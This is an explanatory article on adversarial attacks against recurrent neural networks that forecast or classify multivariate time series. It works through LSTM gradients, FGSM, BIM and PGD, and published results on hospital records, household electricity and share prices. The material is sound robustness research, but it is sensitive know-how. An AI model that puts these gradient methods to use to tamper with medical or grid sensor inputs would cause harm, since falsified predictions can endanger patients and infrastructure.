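# Adversarial Examples Against LSTMs and Other Recurrent Predictors of Multivariate Time Series

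## Recurrent predictors, multivariate series and adversarial inputs

A recurrent neural network (RNN) makes predictions from a series of measurements by reading them one time step at a time and carrying a running summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which researchers have applied to data on electricity demand, aircraft engines, hospital patients, insulin pumps and computer networks. Like other neural networks, an LSTM can make badly wrong predictions after small, deliberately chosen changes to the measurements. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

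In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM on records from the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each patient, the network reads 48 hours of data on 19 quantities, or 912 numbers in total. Six of the quantities are vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, and thirteen are laboratory values, such as sodium and creatinine. The network uses these numbers to make a single prediction of whether the patient will die in hospital.

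### From measurements to a table

Such a record is a multivariate time series: several quantities measured together at successive times. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, write it as

$$X = [x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T], \qquad x_t \in \mathbb{R}^N,$$

which is a table with N rows, one per variable, and T columns, one per time step. The window is the stretch of past steps that the model reads to make one prediction. In Sun and colleagues' case it is 48 hours. Mode and Hoque's model of household electricity use reads 14 hourly steps of seven variables. A long history yields many windows. Beeksma, Verberne and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network*, compressed the last five years of each patient's medical record into 61 monthly columns and slid a window along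 them, so that the network learned to predict from any point in the five years.

Half of the hospital records covered 32 hours or less, so Sun and colleagues padded the short ones to 48 hours. They also filled missing values with the patient's own average. Some of the 912 numbers were therefore never measured, and an attack that changes one of these unmeasured values does not correspond to any event at the bedside.

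Before training, researchers put the variables on a common scale, because a sodium level near 140 would otherwise swamp a blood pH near 7. The usual choice is min-max normalisation, which sends the smallest value of each variable in the data to 0 and the largest to 1:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}.$$

Attackers in published experiments nearly always alter the scaled values, which matters a good deal when judging whether a change is small.

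A recurrent network can use the same table for classification, regression or anomaly detection. In classification, it predicts one of a few categories, such as death or survival. In regression, it predicts a number, such as the months a patient has left to live, as in the work of Beeksma and colleagues. In anomaly detection, it learns the patterns of normal operation and raises an alarm when new readings depart from them. One common anomaly detector uses a regression model to forecast the next readings and raises an alarm when the gap between forecast and measurement exceeds a threshold.

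The usual error measure for regression is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but RMSE is still an average, so four forecasts that each miss by 1 have the same RMSE as three perfect forecasts and one that misses by 2.

For classifiers and alarms, precision is the share of alarms that are right, recall is the share of real events that the model detects, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. Sun and colleagues' network had a precision of 0.41, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.54, so it detected about four in five deaths, but about six in ten of the patients it predicted would die survived. Accuracy would be a poor guide here because only 11.1% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for every patient would be right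 89% of the time without detecting any deaths.

### Inside the LSTM cell

The simplest recurrent network computes its hidden state h from the current measurements and the previous hidden state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b).$$

W and U are tables of weights and b is a list of offsets, all of them set during training. Because the network overwrites h at every step, early information tends to fade, and such networks are hard to train on long series. The LSTM adds a memory cell c, which it updates by addition, and three gates that control the cell. In the form that *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) sets out, with U for the weights on the hidden state, the equations are:

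$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{candidate content}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{memory cell}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
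\end{aligned}
$$

The function σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, so a gate is a list of fractions, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate how much of the candidate content enters, and the output gate how much of the memory passes into the hidden state, from which a final layer computes the prediction. After 24 hourly steps, the cell keeps about 8% of its original content if the forget gate stays at 0.9, and about 79% if it stays at 0.99.

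A single reading enters four of these equations at once, which is useful to an attacker. Changing it alters both the candidate content and the gates, so a false value at noon can affect how much information from the morning the cell keeps. It also changes h, which affects every later step.

The forget gate was added to the original design later. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard cell with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better than the standard cell, and the forget gate was among the cell's most critical parts. Their standard cell also has "peephole" connections, which let the gates depend directly on the memory cell. Many implementations, like the equations above, leave them out.

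The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give it as

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}),\\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})),\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t.
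\end{aligned}
$$

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate memory cell and no output gate. Its update gate z sets what fraction of the old state is replaced by new content. Its reset gate r controls how much of the old state is used to compute that new content. Chung and colleagues found no clear winner between the GRU and the LSTM, and attack studies often test both.

### Adversarial examples for a classifier

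For a classifier f and an original input x, the common definition asks for a changed input x′ with

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single value in the table, and epsilon (ε) is its upper limit. Other versions limit the overall size of the change or the number of values changed.

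This definition does not involve the correct answer. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists three meanings of the term that differ on this point. The first requires only that the prediction change, the second that the new prediction be wrong for the new input, and the third that it be wrong for the original input. The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter the true class, which is why work on images can be less strict about distinguishing them. Both conditions are less certain to hold for a table of sensor readings.

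*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) uses a broader definition, in which an adversarial input is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, as judged against some standard of correct behaviour, however large the change. Most studies of time series still limit the size of the change, with good reason, because an attacker could otherwise substitute another patient's data.

### Why regression needs a threshold

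Mode and Hoque apply the classifier's definition of an adversarial example to regression almost unchanged. They call a series adversarial if it lies within ε of the original and its forecast differs from the original forecast. Because a regression model has no class boundaries to cross, this definition, taken literally, makes almost any small change to the input adversarial. Even a change in the fourth decimal place of one voltage reading will alter the forecast by some trivial amount. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, point out that regression should behave this way, since the output has to respond when the input changes.

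A different forecast need not even be a worse one. Suppose an engine has 50 flights left and the model forecasts 40. If tampering moves the forecast to 48, the output has changed and the error has shrunk from 10 flights to 2. (In their experiments Mode and Hoque report how far RMSE rises under attack, which is a much better yardstick than their definition.)

Some papers avoid the problem by using the worst case as the definition. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no formal definition of an attack, and treats as adversarial whichever input within ε of the original changes the output most. This gives a procedure for finding adversarial examples, but it finds one for every input, even when the model's output barely changes.

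What is missing is a number that marks the harm. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, who studied networks that steer cars, require the predicted steering angle to move by at least a chosen amount θ. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the attacker name a desired output and count the attack as successful when the model's output comes within a tolerance Δ of it. Neither condition refers to the truth. Adding the correct answer y and a tolerable error τ gives a stricter test:

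$$|f(x) - y| \le \tau, \qquad |f(x') - y| > \tau, \qquad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

In an adversarial example, the prediction was good enough before the change and is not good enough after it. Beeksma and colleagues counted a life-expectancy forecast as correct if it fell within 33% of the actual time. Their best model was right in 29% of cases, so in the other 71% there was no correct forecast for an attacker to spoil.

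The value of τ must depend on how the forecast is used, and whether an attack changes a decision is often a better criterion than any fixed error. Suppose an airline services an engine once its forecast life drops below 20 flights. An attack that moves the forecast from 60 to 45 flights doesn't affect that day's decision, but one that moves it from 18 to 22 delays service on a worn engine.

### Noise, adversarial changes and false data

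Some wrong inputs are not attacks on the model. Suppose a monitor forecasts a patient's next hourly heart rate from the last five readings and sounds an alarm when the forecast is above 90. For simplicity, the forecast is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights −0.4, 0.5, −0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 from oldest to newest. An LSTM is far more complicated, but it behaves approximately like such a sum for small enough changes to its input.

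| Input | Five readings | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80, 82, 81, 84, 83 | 85.6 |
| Random noise of 2 beats | 82, 84, 79, 82, 85 | 87.2 |
| Adversarial change of 2 beats | 78, 84, 79, 86, 85 | 91.6 |
| Falsified data | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 126.0 |

The noise and the adversarial change both move every reading by exactly 2 beats. The attacker moves a reading up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, so all five changes raise the forecast instead of partly cancelling. Of the 32 ways to move five readings up or down by 2, only this one takes the forecast above 90.

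The advantage of chosen changes over random ones grows with the size of the table. For a weighted sum of n values with weights of equal size, a chosen change shifts the sum about √n times as much as a random one, or about 30 times as much for the 912 numbers of the hospital record. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail under attack. Nguyen and Raff concede that their own defence, which averages over random points within the limit, may miss the region where the adversarial examples lie. In experiments on images, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues similarly found that attacks need less distortion as resolution rises, though they leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks.

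For the falsified series, however, a forecast of 126 is sensible because the recorded heart rate climbs from 80 to 120. The forecast is wrong only because the record does not match the real patient. An accurate model would also make this error, so improving the network would not help. The remedy is to protect the sensors and the database.

People can see that an altered image still shows a stop sign, but they cannot look at 19 rows of vital signs and laboratory values and confirm that the risk of death is unchanged. Nguyen and Raff state that they assume the true answer stays the same, because they do not know the function that generates it. Whether an altered time series counts as an adversarial example therefore depends almost entirely on the size of ε.

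### What epsilon = 0.2 means

On data scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.2 lets the attacker change every value by up to a fifth of that variable's range. If heart rates in the data run from 40 to 180 beats per minute, that is 28 beats per minute. If sodium runs from 120 to 160 millimoles per litre, it is 8, enough to lower a normal reading of 140 to 132, which a doctor would treat as low. The attacker can also move neighbouring readings in opposite directions, changing the difference between consecutive hourly values by up to two fifths of the range. Adversarial changes this large begin to look like falsified data, and the correct answer may well have changed too.

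A value of 0.2 means something different under other scalings. Many researchers instead subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which makes 0.2 a fifth of a standard deviation, or about 3% of the range for a variable that spans three standard deviations either side of its mean. Mode and Hoque use 0.2 on normalised data without stating which normalisation they applied, so their attack could be anywhere from slight to severe.

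Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, multiply ε by the variance of each input series. Variance has squared units, so on raw data, switching from metres to centimetres would multiply the readings by 100 and the permitted change by 10,000. The benchmark in the *Cauchy-Schwarz* study set ε to 1/255 for images, which is one brightness step, and to 0.1 for tabular data. Values of ε from different papers can be compared only after they are converted back into the units of the data, such as beats, degrees or volts.

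### What the attacker knows and touches

The attacker in the heart-rate example had to know the model's weights to choose the directions, which makes it a white-box attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and recommends such attacks for testing against the worst case. The standard methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and its repeated form, the basic iterative method (BIM), compute the directions from the model's parameters.

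In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. According to NIST, recent techniques usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for an online service, but a ward monitor that makes one prediction an hour would take about six weeks to make 1,000 predictions.

In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids querying the target by training a substitute model, computing adversarial examples on it with full access, and then feeding them to the target. These examples often work on the target too, because different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries. Mode and Hoque describe their transfer tests as black-box attacks, but they trained the substitute and target models on the same data set. An attacker with the victim's training data is closer to what NIST calls grey-box, the range of partial knowledge between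 white-box and black-box.

An attacker may also be limited in how many values they can change. The heart-rate attack was dense, meaning it changed every reading. A sparse attack changes only a few values, usually by larger amounts. Sun and colleagues prefer sparse attacks on medical records because changes to many entries can together indicate a different illness. Zhang and colleagues cap both the share of time steps the attacker may alter and the size of each alteration. By default they alter the most recent steps, where they found forecasts most vulnerable. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) selects time steps as the data arrive, choosing those where the model is confident and the expected error is largest. It raised forecasting error to as much as 2.42 times its normal level while altering fewer than 10% of the time steps.

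Perturbations that are sparse in time require different access from those that are sparse in sensors. Someone who has tampered with one thermometer controls only that sensor's readings, for as long as the tampering lasts. Someone with a few minutes on the network that carries the readings may control every sensor's values, but only for one or two time steps.

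## How gradients through time produce an attack: the 2016 study of recurrent networks

The attacker in the heart-rate example could read the five weights from the forecasting formula. An LSTM has no fixed weight for each reading, but the attacker can use its gradient instead. The gradient is the set of partial derivatives of the output, or of the model's error, with respect to every value in the input table. Each derivative measures how fast the output or error changes when one reading changes, so for small changes it acts as that reading's weight. Training software already computes derivatives of the error with respect to the network's parameters to adjust them. An attacker runs the same calculation with the parameters fixed and the readings as the variables.

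By 2016 researchers had used gradients to attack many image classifiers in which information flows in one direction, from input to output. A recurrent network has a loop, because its hidden state feeds back into itself, and earlier research on gradient attacks had left loops to future work. Papernot and colleagues showed how to handle the loop and then attacked two recurrent networks, one that classifies film reviews and one that turns one numerical series into another.

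### Unfolding the loop

The chain rule differentiates nested functions by multiplying their derivatives. It does not apply directly to a recurrent network drawn as a loop, because the hidden state in that diagram depends on itself. But the hidden state at each time step depends on the state at the step before, so Papernot and colleagues unfold the loop. They write the network out once per time step, with each copy passing its hidden state to the next and all copies sharing the same weights. A 48-hour window becomes an ordinary network 48 layers deep, with a new column of readings entering at each layer.

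People already trained recurrent networks by unfolding them, a technique that dates from the 1980s and is known as backpropagation through time. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM works on any recurrent network with continuous inputs and a differentiable error. They added a method for inputs that are not continuous, such as words, and for attackers who want to change one chosen part of an output series.

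Take the simple recurrent network from before, with hidden state $h_t = \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$, and let its prediction be a weighted sum of the last hidden state, $y = v^\top h_T$. The chain rule then gives the sensitivity of the prediction to the readings at step t:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = v^\top (D_T U)(D_{T-1} U)\cdots(D_{t+1} U)\, D_t W, \qquad D_s = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_s^2).$$

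The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. W carries the change in the readings into the network, and D holds the slopes of the tanh function at each step. Each factor $D_sU$ carries the change one step forward, and v converts the result into a change in the prediction. A change in a reading taken ten steps before the end passes through ten of these factors, and a change in the newest reading passes through none. The network's Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities for every input and every output.

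*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows when a long product of this kind shrinks and when it can grow. Let γ be the steepest slope of the squashing function, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for σ. If the recurrent weights U always stretch the hidden state by a factor of less than 1/γ, every factor in the product shrinks the change, and the sensitivity to old readings falls exponentially with their age. With larger weights the product can grow, and a tiny change early in the window can then have a very large effect at the end.

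The LSTM's memory cell alters the factors. For a single cell, with the previous hidden state held fixed, the equations of the LSTM give

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = f_t, \qquad \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t} = i_t(1-\tilde c_t^{\,2})\,w_c + \tilde c_t\, i_t(1-i_t)\,w_i + c_{t-1} f_t(1-f_t)\,w_f,$$

where the three w's are the weights on the reading. The terms are the reading's effects through the new content, the input gate and the forget gate. The resulting change in the cell then travels to the end of the window multiplied by $f_{t+1}f_{t+2}\cdots f_T$, with smaller or larger corrections through the hidden state. A forget gate near 1 passes gradients back through many steps without decay, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes. This makes LSTMs trainable on long series, and it also gives an attacker a usable route to old readings.

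### The film-review classifier

The first target was an LSTM-based model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It converts each word into 128 numbers, processes the words in order, averages the LSTM's outputs over the review, and computes the two class probabilities from that average. Papernot and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 reviews with a dictionary of 10,000 words. It classified every training review correctly but only 78.21% of about 500 reviews not used in training.

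The algorithm in the 2016 study picks a word and computes the gradient with respect to the 128 numbers that represent it. The signs of the gradient show which way each number should move to lower the score of the current class. The algorithm replaces the word with the dictionary word that lies most nearly in that direction, then repeats this with other words until the network's label changes. In one negative review, it replaced the opening "I" to produce "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", which the network classified as positive.

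The algorithm changed an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words, and the error rate reached 100%. That error rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm can change any number of words and stops only once the label has flipped. The number of changes is more informative, but it was measured on the training reviews, which the network had evidently memorised, and the paper gives no figure for new reviews. The paper also doesn't report how many random replacements would flip a label, so it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the gradient and how much to a fragile classifier.

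The averaging step also makes this network a poor guide to forecasting models. With averaging, every word has a short path to the output through its own hidden state, wherever it appears in the review. In a forecasting model that uses only the last hidden state, an early reading can affect the output only through the hidden states that follow it.

### A network that outputs a series

The second target handled data much more like sensor data, though the experiment was far smaller. The target was a simple recurrent network, without LSTM gates, that takes ten steps of five numbers and outputs ten steps of three. Papernot and colleagues trained it on 100 synthetic pairs of input and output series, in which each output step depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier.

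The Jacobian has a column for each output step. An attacker who wants to change the output at step 5 without changing the others looks for input values with large derivatives in the column for step 5 and small ones in every other column, then moves each of those inputs in the direction given by the sign of its step 5 derivative. In the published example, the attack altered one output value at step 5 and another at step 8, mainly by changing one input value at step 4 and one at step 6. These lags of one and two steps show that the Jacobian reflected the dependence the researchers had built in.

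The evidence is one plotted example. The paper reports no success rate, sets no perturbation limit, and leaves a quantitative test to future work. The example does show that an attacker can target a particular moment in a forecast. This is a greater threat than a general loss of accuracy if, say, a controller acts only on the predicted peak.

Numerical readings are easier to attack than words because the attacker can change them exactly as the gradient indicates. Each word is represented by 128 numbers, which can move up or down in about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, but the dictionary has only 10,000 words, so even the best replacement is usually a poor match. A temperature or voltage can take any value down to the resolution of the sensor. Min-max scaling doesn't prevent such precise changes because it is easy to reverse.

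### FGSM, BIM and PGD

With continuous inputs, the simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

J is the model's error on input x when the correct answer is y. The attacker runs the model once, computes the gradient of the error with respect to every reading, keeps only the signs, and moves each reading by ε in the direction of its sign. For a linear model, this is the most damaging change that moves no reading by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the method also works on neural networks because designers make them behave almost linearly to ease training, and they named the LSTM as an example.

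For a single forecast with squared error, the gradient is $2(f(x)-y)\nabla_x f(x)$, so FGSM pushes the forecast further in whichever direction it is already wrong. The true value y of a live forecast is not yet known, and if the attacker substitutes the model's own forecast for it, the gradient is zero and FGSM changes nothing. The attacker can instead differentiate the forecast itself, adding $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x f)$ to the input to raise the forecast or subtracting the same term to lower it.

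One large step can overshoot, because the gates of an LSTM move as the readings change and the original gradient goes out of date. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x'_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_k, y))\big).$$

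1. Start from the original readings.
2. Compute the gradient at the current, already altered readings.
3. Move every current reading by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
4. Return any reading that is now more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

Step 3 has to start from the altered readings. In their regression paper, Mode and Hoque print the update as X′ = X + η, where X is the original series and η the small step, which discards the changes made in earlier steps. With their settings, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.2, no reading could move by more than 0.001, even after all 200 steps. Such a small change could hardly make BIM do more damage than FGSM, as it does in their results, so the error is probably in the printed listing and not in the code. Their companion paper on aircraft engines, *Crafting Adversarial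 Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020), prints the update correctly as M′ = M′ + η.

The companion paper sets α to ε divided by the number of steps, so a reading reaches the full limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the sign flips halfway, the reading ends up back near its original value. This helps explain why Mode and Hoque find BIM's altered series closer to the original than FGSM's. Kurakin and colleagues used 20 steps of one brightness level for a limit of 16, so a pixel could reach the limit without moving in the same direction at every step. On 50,000 images, they found BIM stronger than FGSM only for limits below 48 levels, beyond which FGSM destroyed the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, 48 levels is 0.19, slightly less than the smaller of the two limits, 0.2 and 0.3, that Mode and Hoque allowed on sensor data.

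Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test:

$$x'_{k+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(x'_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_k, y))\big), \qquad x'_0 \text{ random in } S.$$

S is the set of permitted inputs, and the projection Π moves any point outside S to the nearest point inside it. If the only constraint is that each value may change by at most ε, projection is the same as BIM's clipping, and PGD differs from BIM mainly in its random starting point. The attacker can restart from several points and keep the result with the largest error. A random start also avoids the zero gradient that arises when the attacker uses the model's own forecast as y. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 points around each of several images and found that the final errors clustered tightly, which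 suggests that an attacker relying on gradients would rarely find a much larger error. However, their networks classified images, and the finding may not hold for a recurrent network with saturated gates.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that attacks on forecasters still build on these three methods and compute each window's changes separately, although neighbouring windows share most of their readings.

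### A ten-step example

A memory cell with fixed gates is simple enough to attack by hand. Let the forget gate stay at 0.9, let new readings enter with weight 0.5, and take the cell's content after ten steps as the output:

$$c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t, \qquad \frac{\partial c_{10}}{\partial x_t} = 0.5 \times 0.9^{\,10-t}.$$

The newest reading has a sensitivity of 0.5 and the oldest about 0.194. All ten are positive, so an attacker who wants to raise the output adds ε to every reading. With ε = 0.1 the shift is

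$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + \cdots + 0.9^9) = 0.326.$$

Random changes of the same size, up or down with equal chance, shift the output by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.108. The chosen signs therefore shift the output about three times as far as a typical random change.

If the cell receives 14 channels instead of one, each with weight 0.5, the sign attack shifts the output by 4.56, while the standard deviation for random signs rises to only 0.40. The attack's effect grows 14-fold and the noise's effect grows by a factor of √14, or about 3.7, so the attack now shifts the output more than eleven times as far as typical noise does.

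The forget gate determines where in the window the attack has its effect. The table compares forget-gate values of 0.9 and 0.5 for one channel and ε = 0.1.

| | Forget gate 0.9 | Forget gate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from changing the newest reading | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Shift from changing the oldest reading | 0.019 | 0.0001 |
| Shift from changing all ten | 0.326 | 0.100 |
| Share due to the last three readings | 42% | 88% |

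When the gate forgets faster, the last three readings account for nearly all of the attack's effect, but the attack is also weaker. An attacker who controls only those three readings can shift the output by 0.09 with the faster gate and by 0.14 with the slower one.

### Why recent readings often matter most

The gates of a real LSTM vary from step to step, but the same decay applies approximately. With a constant forget gate f, the cell's memory falls to 37% of its starting value after −1/ln f steps, which is 9.5 steps for f = 0.9 and 1.4 for f = 0.5. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) estimates how long each unit of a trained network retains information from the average value of its forget gate on test data. An attacker with white-box access could use the same estimate to decide which readings are worth changing. With a forget gate of 0.9, the oldest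 reading in a 14-step window has a quarter of the newest one's effect. In the 80-step window of Mode and Hoque's engine model, the oldest reading would have 0.02% of the newest one's effect.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found this concentration in LSTMs that classified brain scans and synthetic data. They attribute it to the forget gate. Their simplified formula overstates the fading because it applies the output gate at every step, but the memory cell passes from one step to the next through the forget gate alone. Their synthetic experiments are more convincing. They generated series of 100 variables over 100 steps, all noise except for one informative block, and trained an LSTM to separate two classes. When the block lay in the first 30 steps, accuracy was 53.4%, little better than guessing, so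 the network was not using those readings and its small gradients there were correct.

When the block lay between steps 30 and 70, accuracy was 98.6%, so the network must have been using those steps, but its gradients overlapped with the informative values by 0.000 on the researchers' measure. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change in the input. A classifier that is already highly confident may barely respond to such a change, even if it would respond strongly to one of realistic size.

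Recent steps tend to be the most vulnerable, for several reasons. This is also true of the pretrained forecasters of Zhang and colleagues, which have no recurrent loop, presumably because the latest values are the most useful for predicting the next ones. Attacks on patient records also tend to target recent hours. The pattern can reverse when a model's output influences what it reads next. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on recurrent agents that control simulated machines, found that corrupting the first half of a run generally did more damage than corrupting the second half, because early errors lingered in the agent's internal state and affected later decisions.

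### When small gradients mislead

On very long inputs the gradient can almost disappear. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2017) describes an attempt to attack an LSTM that reads raw audio, where the gradients were close to zero for the first 60,000 data points. Gong and Poellabauer concluded that FGSM adds a meaningful change only at the end of the recording, so they computed their attack on a non-recurrent substitute network. They call the problem inherent to recurrent networks, but their proof leaves out the recurrent weights, which can keep the gradient from shrinking.

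FGSM can work even when gradients are very small because it uses only the sign of each derivative. A derivative of one billionth still moves the corresponding input reading by the full ε, and in the right direction if the sign is correct. The attack fails when the computer rounds the derivative to zero or when rounding errors determine the sign.

Saturated gates can cause this. The slope of the σ function is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when a gate is half open and 0.0099 when it is at 0.99. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a gate whose input exceeds about 17 rounds to exactly 1, and its computed slope is exactly 0. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) describes learning a long memory as bringing the retained fraction of the cell's content close to 1, which pushes the forget gate towards saturation during training. A forget gate near 1 still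 leaves the direct route to old readings open, but the gradient no longer reflects that a larger change could move the gate itself.

Suppose an input gate depends on one scaled reading x as σ(40x − 24). At x = 0.4 the gate is almost shut (0.0003). Judging by its slope there, raising x by 0.2 would open it by less than 0.003, but at x = 0.6 the gate is exactly half open, and input it had been blocking enters the memory cell. An analyst who judged this model by the size of its gradients would therefore wrongly consider it safe.

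Researchers have made this mistake with other kinds of network. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained image classifiers to saturate and reported strong resistance to gradient attacks. Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* by training a similar network, which had 97.2% accuracy on clean images and 96.6% under plain FGSM. But for 97.9% of the images, every element of the gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM had not changed the image. When they made the σ functions less steep while computing the gradient and fed the resulting images to the original network, its accuracy fell to 1.7%. This was a small feed-forward network, but an LSTM has three σ gates in every cell and applies them at every time step.

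The final layer of a classifier can saturate too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in ballot-reading networks to rounding in models whose predictions were almost completely certain. Papernot and colleagues avoided this problem in their film-review attack by differentiating the scores that the final layer converts into probabilities. This precaution was sensible because their network had learned its training reviews perfectly.

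Misleading gradients produce recognisable signs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven depended on unusable gradients, some of them because of long unrolled computations like those of a recurrent network. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Their warning signs include a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, random search that succeeds where the gradient fails, and an attack that does not improve when ε grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists unusable gradients among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later fails, which is why serious tests of defences use attackers who adapt to them.

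The results of Zhang and colleagues show one of these signs. They attacked four forecasters with PGD and SimBA, a black-box method that tries changes one at a time and keeps those that make the forecast worse. SimBA damaged TimeMoE's forecasts more than PGD did on all eight data sets. On weather data, PGD raised the error by 4% and SimBA by 41%. The researchers suspect that the model's gates cause this difference. Unlike an LSTM's gates, they choose which parts of the network process an input. Averaged over the eight data sets, TimeMoE was the most robust of the four models under PGD and the second least robust under SimBA.

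## Forecasting electricity demand: stored records and live data

Electricity suppliers forecast demand to decide how much generation to schedule. They can run short of power if the forecast is too low, and they pay for generators they don't need if it is too high. Mode and Hoque used one household's records to test how far gradient attacks could push such forecasts. The household's meters logged seven quantities every minute from December 2006 to November 2010: active power (the rate at which the house uses energy), reactive power (which flows back and forth without doing work), voltage, current and the readings of three sub-meters.

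Mode and Hoque converted the record to hourly values, trained three networks on the first three years and tested them on the last. Each network forecast active power from a 14-hour window of all seven variables. The LSTM and the GRU had three layers of 100 units. The third network was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters along the window and carries no hidden state. The LSTM was the most accurate of the three before the attack.

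They repeated the experiment on five years of Google's share price, forecasting the next day's opening price from the previous 60 days. The table gives the rise in RMSE under attack, with ε = 0.2 throughout.

| Model | Power, FGSM | Power, BIM | Share price, FGSM | Share price, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 28.9% |
| CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% | 16.0% | 35.2% |

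These effects are modest, given that the attacker can change every input by up to a fifth of its range (assuming min-max scaling). If the LSTM's errors follow a bell curve and the attack moves every forecast the same distance further from the true value, a shift of about 27% of the unattacked RMSE is enough to produce the 22.9% rise.

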